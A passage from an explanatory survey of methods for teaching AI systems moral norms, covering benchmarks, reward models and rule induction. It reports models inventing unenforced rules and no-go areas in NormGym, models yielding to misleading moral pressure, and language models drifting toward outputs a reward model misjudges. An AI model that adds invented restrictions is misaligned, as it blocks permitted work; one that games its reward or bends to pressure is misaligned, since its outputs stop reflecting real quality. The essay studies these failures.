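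Exceptions cause trouble more gradually. Ten reasons can conflict in 45 pairs, but since the ranking is transitive, as few as nine well-chosen corrections could put them all in order. This works only if each reason keeps its rank regardless of the other facts. If a judge thinks that a child on the bridge matters more than a rescue, but not when the drowning person is also a child, the robot needs another rule for that combination. If every combination of facts needed its own ruling, as a strict particularist might expect, the precedents would decide only cases exactly like those already judged. A designer can detect this problem early by counting how many new judgments fit the existing ranking and how many require another exception.

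## Learning moral judgment directly from labels and preferences

All the methods described so far require people to decide in advance what could matter in a case, whether as a list of duties, a set of candidate norms or a measure of similarity. An end-to-end system doesn't require this because it learns to predict a verdict or a score directly from the text of a case. However, nobody can look up which words in the text produced the verdict.

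### ETHICS and Delphi

Two projects from 2021, ETHICS and Delphi, set the pattern by fine-tuning language models, or training existing models further, on situations paired with verdicts. ETHICS, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is a benchmark of short, labeled written cases that covers commonsense morality, justice, duties and virtues. Delphi, by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, is a language model that gives moral verdicts on described situations. Jiang and colleagues described it again in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls both projects pioneering.

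Critics objected that Delphi aimed to judge what is right but had learned what people tend to say. The objection applies to any system that learns only from labels, since it can at best match the people who labeled its examples. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) reviews studies in which language models changed their verdicts when the same situation was paraphrased or the format was trivially changed. If a model had learned the norm behind the labels, such changes should not affect its verdicts.

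In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) turned cases from ETHICS into two-option questions for nine models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They told each model that experts or a majority favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, the models corrected 40 percent of their wrong answers under helpful pressure and gave up 32 percent of their right ones under misleading pressure. On moral questions, both rates were 37 percent. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models cannot tell helpful moral pressure from misleading moral pressure.

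However, the models' accuracy on the moral questions before any pressure averaged 50.3 percent, which is about chance. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the labels, it should abandon answers labeled right and answers labeled wrong equally often, so the equal rates follow from the accuracy. GPT-4o's score of only 48.6 percent is more puzzling. A fault in the conversion to two-option questions could explain it just as well as a lack of moral knowledge could.

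### How reward models go wrong

Developers train a reward model, usually a neural network, by adjusting its scores until the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices. Suppose the network gives a score of 0.2 to the response a rater chose and 0.5 to the other. The formula then gives her choice a probability of only 43 percent. Training pushes the first score up and the second down, in proportion to the remaining 57 percent. Once the chosen response leads by 3 points, the push is about a twelfth as strong, and the pair hardly affects training.

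Training a network on raters' preferences picks up anything that separates chosen responses from rejected ones, whether or not the raters cared about it. Suppose people ask for advice on breaking bad news, and the responses that raters choose are both kinder and longer than the others. A network that scores length fits these comparisons as well as one that scores kindness. The two networks disagree only when the kinder response is shorter, and if the data include no such pair, nothing in training favours the network that scores kindness. Whichever network results will still score a short, kind response, without any sign that the case is unfamiliar.

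Developers make the problem worse when they use the scores to choose responses. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of 100 responses, its score will on average be 3.5 above the mean, but its true quality will be only 1.8 above. If the responses are unfamiliar and the errors are three times as large, the chosen response's score rises to 7.9 above the mean, while its true quality falls to 0.8 above. In a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar responses, the highest-scoring one will usually be unfamiliar, because unfamiliar responses have the largest errors.

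Training a language model to get high scores repeats this selection many times, so the model tends to drift towards the responses that the reward model scores least accurately. Developers can counter the drift by having raters compare the new responses and retraining the reward model on their choices.

### What pretraining adds

These systems start with background knowledge that nobody wrote down as features or rules. Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous amount of text, mainly by having it predict what comes next. Someone can then put the four labelled cases from the first section into a prompt and ask about the surgeon's slip. The model can draw on what it has absorbed about surgery, negligence and consent, although no label mentions any of them.

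*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) gives a rough measure of how well language models identify the considerations relevant to a moral dilemma. It uses MoReBench, a set of dilemmas with rubrics in which philosophers listed the points a good analysis should cover. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote free analyses of 100 dilemmas, they scored between 68 and 72 percent against these rubrics. Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison unfair, since nobody puts every relevant consideration into one answer. When they had the models write rubrics instead, these covered 84 to 89 percent of what the philosophers had listed.

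A version of Llama with only 3 billion parameters also covered 81 percent, although its free analyses scored 54. The test is probably easy if such a small model comes so close to the best ones. A long list that mentions honesty, consent and harm to bystanders will match much of what a philosopher writes about almost any dilemma. The result is still good evidence that models can identify the relevant considerations, but weaker evidence that they can tell which one should win, which the robot on the bridge had to learn from its judge.

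Pretraining also makes good results harder to interpret. If a language model judges a new case correctly after seeing four examples, the examples may have taught it a norm, led it to apply one it had already learned in pretraining, or made no difference. An experimenter can rule out the last possibility by testing the model on the same case without the examples. Distinguishing the first two requires a norm that cannot have appeared in the pretraining data.

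### Verdicts with and without steps

Liu, Jiang and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning on verdicts teaches models much about morality. They trained BERT, a small older language model, to name the moral value at stake in a situation. Kicking a child out of his own birthday party and hiding marijuana use from one's mother both came under "authority", although the sentences describing them have almost nothing in common. BERT did far better on the cases it had trained on than on new ones. In a simplified version with two categories, increasing the number of training cases from 1,000 to 210,000 did not improve accuracy on new cases in one dataset and improved it only slightly in another. Accuracy approached 100 percent on a comparison task, telling positive sentences from negative ones.

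They then fine-tuned two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, to give moral judgments. For each new case, they split a sample of training cases in half by how similar the model's internal representation of each was to that of the new case. In at least 97 percent of new cases, the model gave more probability to the judgments attached to the more similar half. Liu, Jiang and colleagues conclude that these models generalize through similarity of language and miss what morally similar cases share.

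The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because a judge who follows precedent also gives similar cases similar verdicts, and this test cannot distinguish her sense of similarity from one based on wording. Some of BERT's difficulty may also come from the labels. People can reasonably disagree about whether hiding marijuana from one's mother is a matter of authority, and they disagree less about whether a sentence is positive.

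Naming the value at stake before the verdict did help. On one dataset it raised the word overlap between Mistral's judgments and the correct ones from 0.23 to 0.46. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended this idea in *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models*. Their cases were replies to prompts, and annotators had marked each reply "agree", "disagree" or "neutral". For each training case, a DeepSeek model wrote out the action involved, its consequences, the values it upheld or violated, and the reply's attitude to those consequences. Small models then learned to produce these steps before the verdict. The table shows their accuracy on new cases after training on 23,500.

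| Model | Verdict only | General step-by-step reasoning | Action, consequences, values, attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 18% | 64% | 70% |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 25% | 67% | 77% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 49% | 64% | 70% |

Guessing among three verdicts would be right about a third of the time, so something other than a lack of moral knowledge must have lowered the scores in the first column, at least for the two Llama models. The sounder comparison is between the last two columns, where the moral steps added 6 to 10 points. In this study, the modest amount of structure chosen by the designers helped more than raising the number of training cases from 5,000 to 23,500, which brought no reliable gain. But Liu, Chen and colleagues used only cases on which every annotator agreed, and a fixed list of steps may help less where people disagree about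 which value is at stake.

### Learning a moral theory from 119 dilemmas

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) tried to teach a model a whole approach to ethics. They started from 680 dilemmas that human annotators had found ambiguous, each with two options. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through every dilemma three times, as a utilitarian, a deontologist (who asks what her duties are) and a virtue ethicist (who asks what a good person would do). In one dilemma, a soldier finds a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian verdict was to kill him, and the other two were to refuse.

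An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed. They used 119 of them to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with reinforcement learning, and tested it on another 50. They did a separate training run for each theory, in which the model gained 3 points for choosing the option that the theory favoured and lost 1 point for choosing the other. It could earn up to 2 more points by using words from a list associated with the theory. The test prompts did not mention any theory.

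The total score is divided among the three theories. Utilitarianism's share rose from 0.207 to 0.964 in its run, and deontology's rose from 0.207 to 0.657 in its own. Virtue ethics started at 0.586 and did not improve.

An and Du calculated these scores by measuring how often the model's choices matched each theory and then stretching the differences with an exponential function, so the scores are not accuracy rates. If the function multiplied the differences by ten, for example, final scores of 0.964 for utilitarianism and 0.014 for deontology would mean that the model matched the utilitarian choice 42 percentage points more often. They also report each run's best score on the 50 test dilemmas, which inflates the results. The deontological run peaked halfway through training and then got worse.

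The model may also have learned shortcuts. The training method compares four answers to the same dilemma and reinforces the better ones. When all four choose the same option, only the keywords affect which is rated better, so training reinforces utilitarian-sounding language. The model could also rely on the order of the options. Claude chose the second option in 41 percent of dilemmas when answering as a utilitarian but in only 25 percent when answering as a deontologist, and in the published examples the second option is the drastic one, such as shooting somebody or assisting a suicide. A model that had only learned to prefer drastic options would therefore look partly utilitarian. Testing it on dilemmas in which utilitarianism recommends restraint would reveal this shortcut.

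Even if the transfer is real, Qwen had almost certainly learned a lot about utilitarianism in pretraining. It only had to learn from the 119 dilemmas which familiar theory to apply, a much smaller task than working out a theory from cases. That would still be useful to developers, who often want a model to apply a known approach consistently.

### Judgments that shift with the facts

A fixed set of dilemmas cannot show whether a model responds to the right facts, so Sauter and Schirmer varied 302 dilemmas from the same source as An and Du. In each dilemma, one option breaks a moral rule such as "do not kill". They used GPT-4o to write versions that spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, described the suffering it would relieve, or replaced strangers with family. They put every version to 22 models 60 times, varying the phrasing of the question and the order of the options so that neither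 would bias the results.

In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually kept the rule. The variations made nearly all of them more likely to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Stricter models shifted about as much as lenient ones.

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. Family ties shifted people's verdicts the most, by 12 points, and an explicit statement of the benefits shifted them the least, by 8. Most models responded most to the benefits, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suffering and family. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not always agree with them about what should change a verdict. GPT-4o-mini matched people on 65 percent of the originals and OpenHermes, a small model built on Mistral, on only 35 percent, but OpenHermes followed the human shifts more closely when benefits or suffering were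 added. These comparisons are rough because they rest on only 20 dilemmas.

It is reasonable to give more weight to a rule-breaking option when it would save lives, so these shifts are not errors in themselves. But every variation added a reason to break the rule, so a model that weighed the reasons would shift in the same direction as one that leaned towards whatever the last added sentence favoured. Adding facts that support keeping the rule, or that are irrelevant to it, would help distinguish the two models. Zhu and Lazar cite a study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' judgments by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases.

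### Hidden norms in NormGym

In all these tests, a model could already have learned the relevant norm. Li and colleagues built NormGym to remove that advantage, using the 50 arbitrary norms mentioned earlier. It measures what they call normative competence, the ability to infer a community's expectations from how its members behave and react, and then comply with them.

The norms fall into four families: access, such as leaving only by the left door; procedure, such as moving only on even-numbered turns; coordination, such as queueing in a zigzag; and allocation of shared resources, such as reserving one group of seats for people in orange shirts. A newcomer spends 200 steps in a café with five to nine other agents, at least one of whom ignores the norm. Agents can break the norm, but each violation displays a red cross that everyone can see, and the offender loses 20 points, twice what an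 agent gains for reaching a goal.

After the 200 steps, Li and colleagues freeze the model's last written statement of the norm and give the model new errands in the café and in an unfamiliar place such as a library. They arrange each errand so that the shortest route breaks the norm, so the model can't comply by luck.

| Model | Errand done without a violation, café | Same, unfamiliar place | Goals reached in the café, violations ignored |
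|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% | 51% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 41% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 17% | 90% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3% | 4% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1% | 1% | 38% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 91% | 89% | 100% |

The two best models lost only 3 or 4 points in an unfamiliar place, so what they had learned was not tied to the café. The four small models could barely run the errands, so their scores are a poor measure of how well these models learn norms.

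The table counts errands, not how often a model found the norm. Li and colleagues scored the models' written statements separately, with GPT-5.6 Sol as judge. The stronger models' statements improved quickly over the first 50 steps, then levelled off well below the maximum score, although the models kept breaking norms and being penalized for it.

Claude Opus 5 often listed four or more rules. Of all the rules it stated, 43 percent were invented and another 29 percent repeated its instructions. In one run, it described the correct queue but added an exit route and several no-go areas that nobody had enforced. The Bayesian learner in the orchard made a similar mistake when it accepted nine false norms. An invented ban does little harm in NormGym as long as some route to the goal stays open, so a cautious model can do well with a poor account of the norm, but in a workplace, a robot that refused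 to cross half the floor would soon annoy people.

The set-up may partly explain why the models learned mainly from their own violations and hardly at all from watching others comply. When a model was penalized, its instructions for the next step mentioned the penalty in words, whereas other agents' penalties appeared only as crosses in the picture. Each model's memory held the last ten steps and up to five earlier steps with penalties. The 173 moves that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to learn from were spread over 56 steps, so it could only ever review a fraction of them at once. Testing the models with a full record of everyone's moves and penalties would show how much of the weakness comes from the models rather than the set-up.

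Most people who tried the same task said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes. The best human performance on each norm averaged 88 percent. Each norm had about four attempts, so this figure shows that people can solve the task, but not how well a typical person does.

Training on norms helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, which came from the same families. The untrained model completed 0 percent of its errands without a violation. The best training method, which combined choosing permitted actions with judging other agents' moves, raised that share to 14 percent. The trained models still learned almost nothing from watching others.

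### Copying habits along with norms

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested normative competence in conversation. A small newcomer model, Gemma-3 4B, answers hard exam questions and can discuss them with two GPT-5-nano agents, which reply only "No response" if its messages break a hidden norm. The 48 norms include ending messages with "(end)" and replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal".

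The newcomer largely failed to follow the norms when its only help was a memory of its last ten discussions, and so did a Claude Sonnet model in the same position. Wynn and colleagues then added a second model to edit the newcomer's messages to fit the community. The edited messages followed the norm 69 percent of the time on average with Gemma 4 31B as editor, 36 percent with Qwen3 8B and 35 percent with GPT-5 Nano. Inserting a symbol or a phrase was fairly easy, but using a word an exact number of times was hard. Some of the improvement may come from the editors' instructions, several of which mentioned a hidden rule. The newcomer's instructions encouraged it to keep the discussion going but did not mention one.

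Next, Wynn and colleagues gave individual agents habits that nobody enforced. The editors copied these too, and those that followed the norm best also copied the most habits. One editor correctly worked out that every message needed a lightning bolt, but also decided that messages needed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". One type of editor had instructions to make messages consistent with past conversations, so some copying was to be expected. But editors designed to compare accepted messages with rejected ones also copied habits, at a lower rate.

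Three-year-olds also take a stranger's arbitrary action to be a norm, but preschoolers copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback. Wynn and colleagues added a drawback by limiting messages to 200 words and choosing long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. The editors still copied the habits. With Gemma 4 31B, both the newcomer's accuracy on the questions and its rate of following the norm fell by more than half.

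A larger model did better on a similar test in NormGym. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had handled perfectly and gave all the other agents an unenforced habit, such as pausing after every step. The model still handled six of the eight perfectly and never mistook the habit for the norm itself, although in one of the other two it interpreted the pauses as a rule about queueing and right of way.

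The newcomer in *Reading the Room* also had a harder problem, because a refusal applies to a whole message, whereas a NormGym penalty applies to a single move. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems ask whether a message would still have been refused without a particular habit. A newcomer could test this by leaving out one suspected marker at a time and seeing whether the others still answer. Testing the lightning bolt, the star, "side" and "velmish" would take at most four messages.

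## Using language models to write rules from examples

When asked why the punch and the careless driving were wrong while the surgeon's cut was fine, a language model will offer a rule in plain English. The rule may sound right without fitting the cases, so several recent methods have a language model propose rules and then check each one, for example by counting how many of the judged cases it gets right. Nobody has to list the features in advance, as GenEth's ethicist did, and people can still read and correct the rules, which they can't do with a reward model. Most experiments on these methods have used puzzles or ordinary preferences between chatbot responses, and very few have used moral judgments.

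### Inverse Constitutional AI

In constitutional AI, developers write the principles and a language model uses them to judge responses. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the judgments and look for the principles. Given a set of comparisons between two responses, their method tries to find

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big)\quad \text{subject to}\quad |c|\le n.$$

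Here p_o stands for the original choices, p_M(c) for the choices that language model M makes after reading constitution c, and n for the largest number of principles allowed. The search has five steps:

1. **Generate.** A language model sees one comparison at a time, with the choice somebody made, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. **Cluster.** The model proposes nearly the same principle for many comparisons, so an algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
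3. **Deduplicate.** The method keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. **Test.** For each remaining principle and each comparison, a language model records whether the principle favours the first response, the second or neither.
5. **Filter.** The method drops principles that don't help to reproduce the choices, and those that apply to fewer than 10 percent of comparisons. It ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong votes and keeps the top n.

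In the earlier example of advice on breaking bad news, raters always chose responses that were both kinder and longer, so "select the kinder response" and "select the longer response" would pass this test with equal scores. But a developer who reads the constitution will see the principle about length and can delete it.

Findeis and colleagues tested the method on people's preferences between responses to everyday requests, using 65 comparisons to write each constitution and 65 others to test it. GPT-4o agreed with people about as often with a constitution as without one, because its own choices already matched most of theirs. The researchers therefore also ran the test with every label reversed. GPT-4o agreed with 27 percent of the reversed labels without a constitution and 66 percent with one, so the principles conveyed preferences from the examples that differed from GPT-4o's own choices.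 However, a judge that always gave the opposite of GPT-4o's usual answer would have agreed with 73 percent.

More data did not help. Constitutions written from 324 reversed comparisons reached 61 percent. The choice of judge mattered a great deal. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance with the same constitutions that GPT-4o could follow.

A reward model fine-tuned on the same small datasets adapted less well than the constitutions. Findeis and colleagues concede that a reward model trained on far more comparisons might outperform the constitutions. One would expect this if the language model's background knowledge was making up for scarce data.

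### Why a list of principles is not yet a decision rule

Suppose a constitution has two principles: choose the more honest response, and choose the response that causes less distress. A woman asks a chatbot whether the speech she gave at her father's funeral was any good. Response A tells her that it rambled, and response B praises it. A man asks whether the lump on his neck could be serious. Response A tells him to see a doctor this week, and response B tells him not to worry.

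In both cases, honesty favours A and avoiding distress favours B, so the list doesn't settle either one. Putting honesty first gives A twice, putting distress first gives B twice, and a majority vote gives two ties. Many people would choose B for the woman, to spare her distress, and A for the man, to warn him. A method that uses only which response each principle favours can't make both choices, because that information is the same in both cases. A language model that reads the responses can, but only by using a standard that isn't on the list, such as the danger to the man's life. GenEth's driving rule had a similar gap when a child ran into the road, and Horty's rankings of reasons are meant to fill such gaps.

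Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much the method of combining principles matters. They used six language models with each of three datasets of people's preferences, making 18 set-ups: AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, whose conversations include social and ethical topics. Each constitution had 30 principles. They also tried a refined version of the method, which discards weak principles early and has the model rewrite middling ones based on where those principles succeeded and failed. The rewritten principles often contain exceptions, such as a preference for concrete details unless the user asked for brevity.

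| How the principles' votes became a choice | Accuracy on new comparisons, original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| A language model read the constitution and judged | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate principle that applied decided | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Many small decision trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Given the same original principles, the language model and the majority vote made the same choice in 73 percent of comparisons. In the other 27 percent, the outcome depended on how the constitution was applied. Refinement raised agreement to 78 percent.

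The language model's gain of one point came almost entirely from AlpacaEval, where its average accuracy rose from 64.9 to 68.0 percent. On PRISM, the closest of the three datasets to moral questions, its accuracy fell from 68.2 to 67.8 percent. Refinement helped the majority vote more, raising its accuracy on PRISM from 63.5 to 66.5 percent. This result is more useful because anyone can check a majority vote by hand. When a simple count works nearly as well as letting a language model decide, the written principles account for more of the choices.

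Every method in the table used the principles, so the study doesn't show how well the same models would have judged without them. Many of the original principles were also too narrow to be useful. One principle in the study, which rewards more specific hashtags, is not much better than a rule that lists the punch and the careless driving by name. When DeepSeek wrote the principles for AlpacaEval, half of them applied to at most 0.4 percent of the training comparisons. On average they were right 88 percent of the time in training, but only 59 percent on new comparisons.

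A decision tree consults one principle at a time, and people can read it if it is small. But Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints to reproduce a majority vote among an odd number d of principles. For 29 principles that is at least 16,384 endpoints, whereas a fixed order of priority needs only 59. A designer who keeps the tree small enough to read will therefore tend to get a rule that ranks the principles, even if the raters were adding up many small considerations.

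### The same words in different models

Different models can interpret the same principle differently. When two models both classified an original principle as applicable to a comparison, they agreed on which response it favoured 72 percent of the time. Refining the principles barely changed this rate. Much of the disagreement came from inconsistency within individual models, since a model that applied the same principle twice gave the same answer only 81 percent of the time.

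Different models also wrote different constitutions from the same choices. On PRISM, DeepSeek's principles included showing an understanding of the user's concern, while GPT-4o-mini's included inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice about cash flow. Using their own constitutions, the two models predicted new choices with almost equal accuracy, at 65.7 and 66.0 percent. As with the sixteen rules that fitted four labels, accuracy could not show which account of the raters' reasons was right. An auditor who read only one of these constitutions would be too confident about what the raters valued.

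### Learning how much each principle counts

A designer can also have the system learn how to combine the principles. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, built a reward model that scores each response y on ten named concepts, including honesty, safety and readability. A second network reads the user's prompt x and decides how much each concept should count:

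$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\,c_k(x,y).$$

Because the weights depend on the prompt, such a model could treat the speech and the lump differently. Suppose its concepts included honesty and sparing distress, and response A scored 1 point higher than response B on honesty and 1 point lower on sparing distress. If the weights for the speech were 0.3 on honesty and 0.7 on sparing distress, A's total would be 0.4 lower than B's, and the Bradley–Terry formula would give A a 40 percent chance of being preferred. If the weights for the lump were 0.9 and 0.1, A's total would be 0.8 higher and its chance 69 percent. A developer could read these weights but would not know why the network had changed them.

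The experiment mostly concerned how to learn from fewer labels. Laguna and colleagues collected the concept labels that the model estimated would be most informative. Its concept scores improved faster than with randomly chosen labels, but its accuracy in predicting preferences stayed about the same. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels for a general dataset of chatbot responses. None of the ten concepts covers consent or a broken promise, so applying the method to moral judgments would again raise the problem of choosing features.

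### Adding learned rules to a reward model

Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AutoRule*, kept an ordinary reward model and added rules to it. They gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 a sample of 256 comparisons and asked it to explain each choice. The model then extracted rules from its own reasoning and merged the duplicates, which left 1 or 2 percent of the original number. During training, a smaller language model checked which rules each response satisfied. The reward was

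$$r_{\text{total}} = 10 \times \frac{\text{rules satisfied}}{\text{all rules}} - 7.5 + r_{\text{model}} - \text{penalty},$$

where r_model is the ordinary reward model's score and the penalty discourages large changes to the language model. A response that satisfies three quarters of the rules gains nothing from them, and one that satisfies them all gains 2.5 points. Every rule counts equally, so if two rules conflict, the ordinary reward model breaks the tie.

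Wang and Xiong trained Llama-3-8B with this reward and with several versions of the ordinary one. All versions used the same reward model, which was trained on a filtered set of 33,000 comparisons.

| Test | Best result without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback: wins against the model before this training | 76.1% | 77.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0: wins against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length | 16.8% | 21.6% |
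| MT-Bench: score out of 10, first question | 7.98 | 7.88 |
| MT-Bench: score out of 10, follow-up question | 7.38 | 7.83 |

The clearest gain was on AlpacaEval 2.0, but the rules may not account for all of it. The checking model was told to pass a response only if it was concise and satisfied the rule. In two further runs, which changed the scaling of the rule score or dropped the demand for concision, the win rate fell to 14.5 and 16.5 percent, no better than without rules. An ordinary reward with a length penalty reached only 16.2 percent, so brevity alone doesn't explain the gain either. The rules seem to have helped only when combined with the right instructions and scaling.

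The rules also slowed the drift towards responses that score well without being good. During a second pass through the training data, two of the three versions without rules began to do worse on UltraFeedback, while the version with rules stayed about the same. A few of the extracted rules concern ethics, such as one about legal compliance and professional advice, but most are about clarity, accuracy and tone, and none of the tests measured moral judgment.

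### Stating the principle in advance

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) have people write the principles and train a reward model to follow whichever one it is given. They wrote 200 principles about the content, structure, tone, logic and style of responses, and used 150 for training. On their own benchmark, which uses the other 50, the model ranked pairs of responses correctly 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 67.4 percent for a version trained and tested without principles.

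That gap is partly a result of the test's design. If one principle requires brevity and another requires detailed examples, the correct ranking of the same two responses may reverse. A model that isn't given the principle has to rank them the same way in both cases, just as the three-feature learner had to give the same verdict on the late bicycle and the one that was on time.

RM-Bench is a fairer test because its standard stays the same throughout. In its hard part, a model must choose between a correct, plain response and an incorrect one that is longer or better formatted. Given a principle that put accuracy before presentation, RewardAnything chose correctly 84.4 percent of the time, while the best conventional reward model in the comparison scored 56.1 percent. Qwen3-8B, the language model from which Yu and colleagues built RewardAnything, scored 74.4 percent with the same principle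 and no extra training. Much of the advantage therefore came from using a language model that can reason about a stated principle, and the extra training added ten points.

Principles written with clear priorities and structured rules generally worked best, which fits what Clifford and colleagues found about unranked lists.

In a case study closer to moral norms, Yu and colleagues wrote a single principle about refusing harmful requests, accepting safe ones, and offering kind alternatives when refusing. They used it as the only source of reward while training Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts. The trained model wrongly refused slightly fewer safe requests, still refused most unsafe ones, and more often offered an alternative when it refused. The study shows how a model can apply a norm that researchers wrote, but it doesn't show how a model can learn one from cases. A developer could combine the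 two approaches by extracting a principle from judged cases, having people revise it, and then using it in training as Yu and colleagues did.

### Checking rules by logic

Principles written in English can be interpreted in different ways, both when a model tests them and when it applies them. Rules in formal logic remove this ambiguity, and two recent methods use a language model to help find such rules.

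*Abductive Logical Rule Induction by Bridging Inductive Logic Programming and Multimodal Large Language Models* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called ILP-CoT. A language model, which can also read images, lists facts about each example and proposes some rules. The method keeps only the form of each proposed rule. If the model suggests that dogs are blue, a classical inductive logic programming (ILP) program called Metagol receives the template "? are ?" and searches for a rule of that form that fits the facts, such as "cats are yellow". If no rule fits, the model checks its facts again. The language model thus sets the limits on a rule's form, which programmers of older ILP systems wrote by hand.

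One test of ILP-CoT used pictures of coloured shapes, sorted into categories by hidden rules. The training pictures contained a misleading regularity (large cubes were always grey, for example) that was absent from the test pictures. A small Qwen model classified 52 percent of the test pictures correctly when asked directly, and 82 percent with ILP-CoT. The benefit was much smaller on ARC, a set of grid puzzles. GPT-4o solved 5 percent of the puzzles when asked directly, 9 percent with similar steps but no logic search, and 10 percent with the search.

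Peng and colleagues' results on negative examples matter more for learning norms. They gave GPT-4o images that an imaginary user liked and disliked, and asked for the rule behind the user's taste. With five liked images, human raters judged 38 percent of its rules completely correct. When it also saw five disliked images, the figure fell to 14 percent. ILP-CoT, which includes GPT-4o, reached 63 percent with all ten images. Peng and colleagues suggest that without a formal check, negative examples lead the model to add exceptions and contradict itself. In moral learning, the negative examples are the cases labelled "fine", such as the surgeon's cut and the watered plants, so a learner that mishandles them loses much of what a teacher can tell it.

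*ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) lets the language model write complete rules. In each round the model proposes three, and a Prolog program tests them against every example. If none succeeds, the model receives feedback on whether its best rule was too broad or too narrow, along with some of the examples that the rule got wrong. The method keeps a rule that covers some positive examples and no negative ones, and the model then works on the remaining examples. The paper compares this method with Popper, an ILP system that searches without a language model, on 30 tasks such as programming exercises and the rules of games.

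| System | Tasks solved | Average rounds | Average rounds, names removed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | 30 | 6.8 | – | 82 seconds |
| ALBI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 334 seconds |
| ALBI with Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 398 seconds |
| ALBI with GPT 5.4 Pro | 30 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1,632 seconds |

The language models needed fewer attempts than Popper but much more time. They also had fewer limits on the form of a rule, since Popper was given a maximum number of variables, conditions and clauses. Every system solved every task, so the experiment can't show which would do better on harder ones. The tasks came from Popper's own collection and contained no wrong labels.

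The fourth column comes from a test in which Benterki and colleagues replaced meaningful names such as "parent" with codes such as "p1", so that the language models had to work from the examples alone. All three models still solved every task. Moral researchers could run the same test on the punch, the careless driving, the cut and the watering by renaming harm, consent and intention p1, p2 and p3. A model that produced "p1 without p2" would have learned the rule from the labels. If it succeeded only with the original names, it would probably be repeating a norm from its pretraining data.

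However, a formal check catches only the errors that the examples expose. In one task with no negative examples, GPT 5.4 Pro wrote a correct rule, then made it incorrect while trying to shorten it. The shorter rule still passed every test.

*A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (Phua, 2026) removes feature names altogether. Phua trained a neural network on random logical formulas, and it describes each feature by statistics such as how often the feature occurs in positive and negative examples. These rates alone are not enough to identify the rule in the four labelled cases. Harm was present in both wrong actions and in one of the two fine ones, a difference of 50 percentage points. Missing consent shows the same difference, and so does missing intention, which occurred in one wrong action and neither fine one. But the conjunction that fits the cases does not include intention.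 Phua's network therefore also uses information about which examples each feature covers. Removing the names prevents the network from reproducing familiar norms, but it also gives up everything people already know about harm and consent.

### Where correct rules get lost

When these methods fail, the language model may never have proposed the right rule, or a later step may have thrown it away. Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025) separated these causes in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, using number puzzles. Each puzzle shows how a hidden rule changes lists of numbers, such as by removing repeats and sorting the rest from largest to smallest. A language model writes 64 possible rules in English, condenses them to eight, and turns each into several programs, which it revises when they fail on the examples. One puzzle can take 257 calls to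 the model. The method learned about as many of the 100 rules as people did, and more than language models that wrote a program directly.

At least one of the 64 proposals was correct in 46 percent of trials. After the model condensed them, a correct rule remained in only 34 percent, so this step lost about a quarter of the successes. Inverse Constitutional AI could lose good rules in a similar way, because it keeps one random principle from each group before testing any of them. If "respect the user's wishes" and "obey the user's instructions" are in the same group, the method may discard the better one.

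The final programs did better than the English rules, solving about 62 percent of trials. When neither the 64 proposals nor the eight summaries contained the right rule, the programs still gave the right answer on the new example 37 percent of the time. A correct verdict on the next case is therefore weak evidence that a system has found the right norm, and an English explanation may not describe the program that produced the verdict.

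### Applying these methods to moral cases

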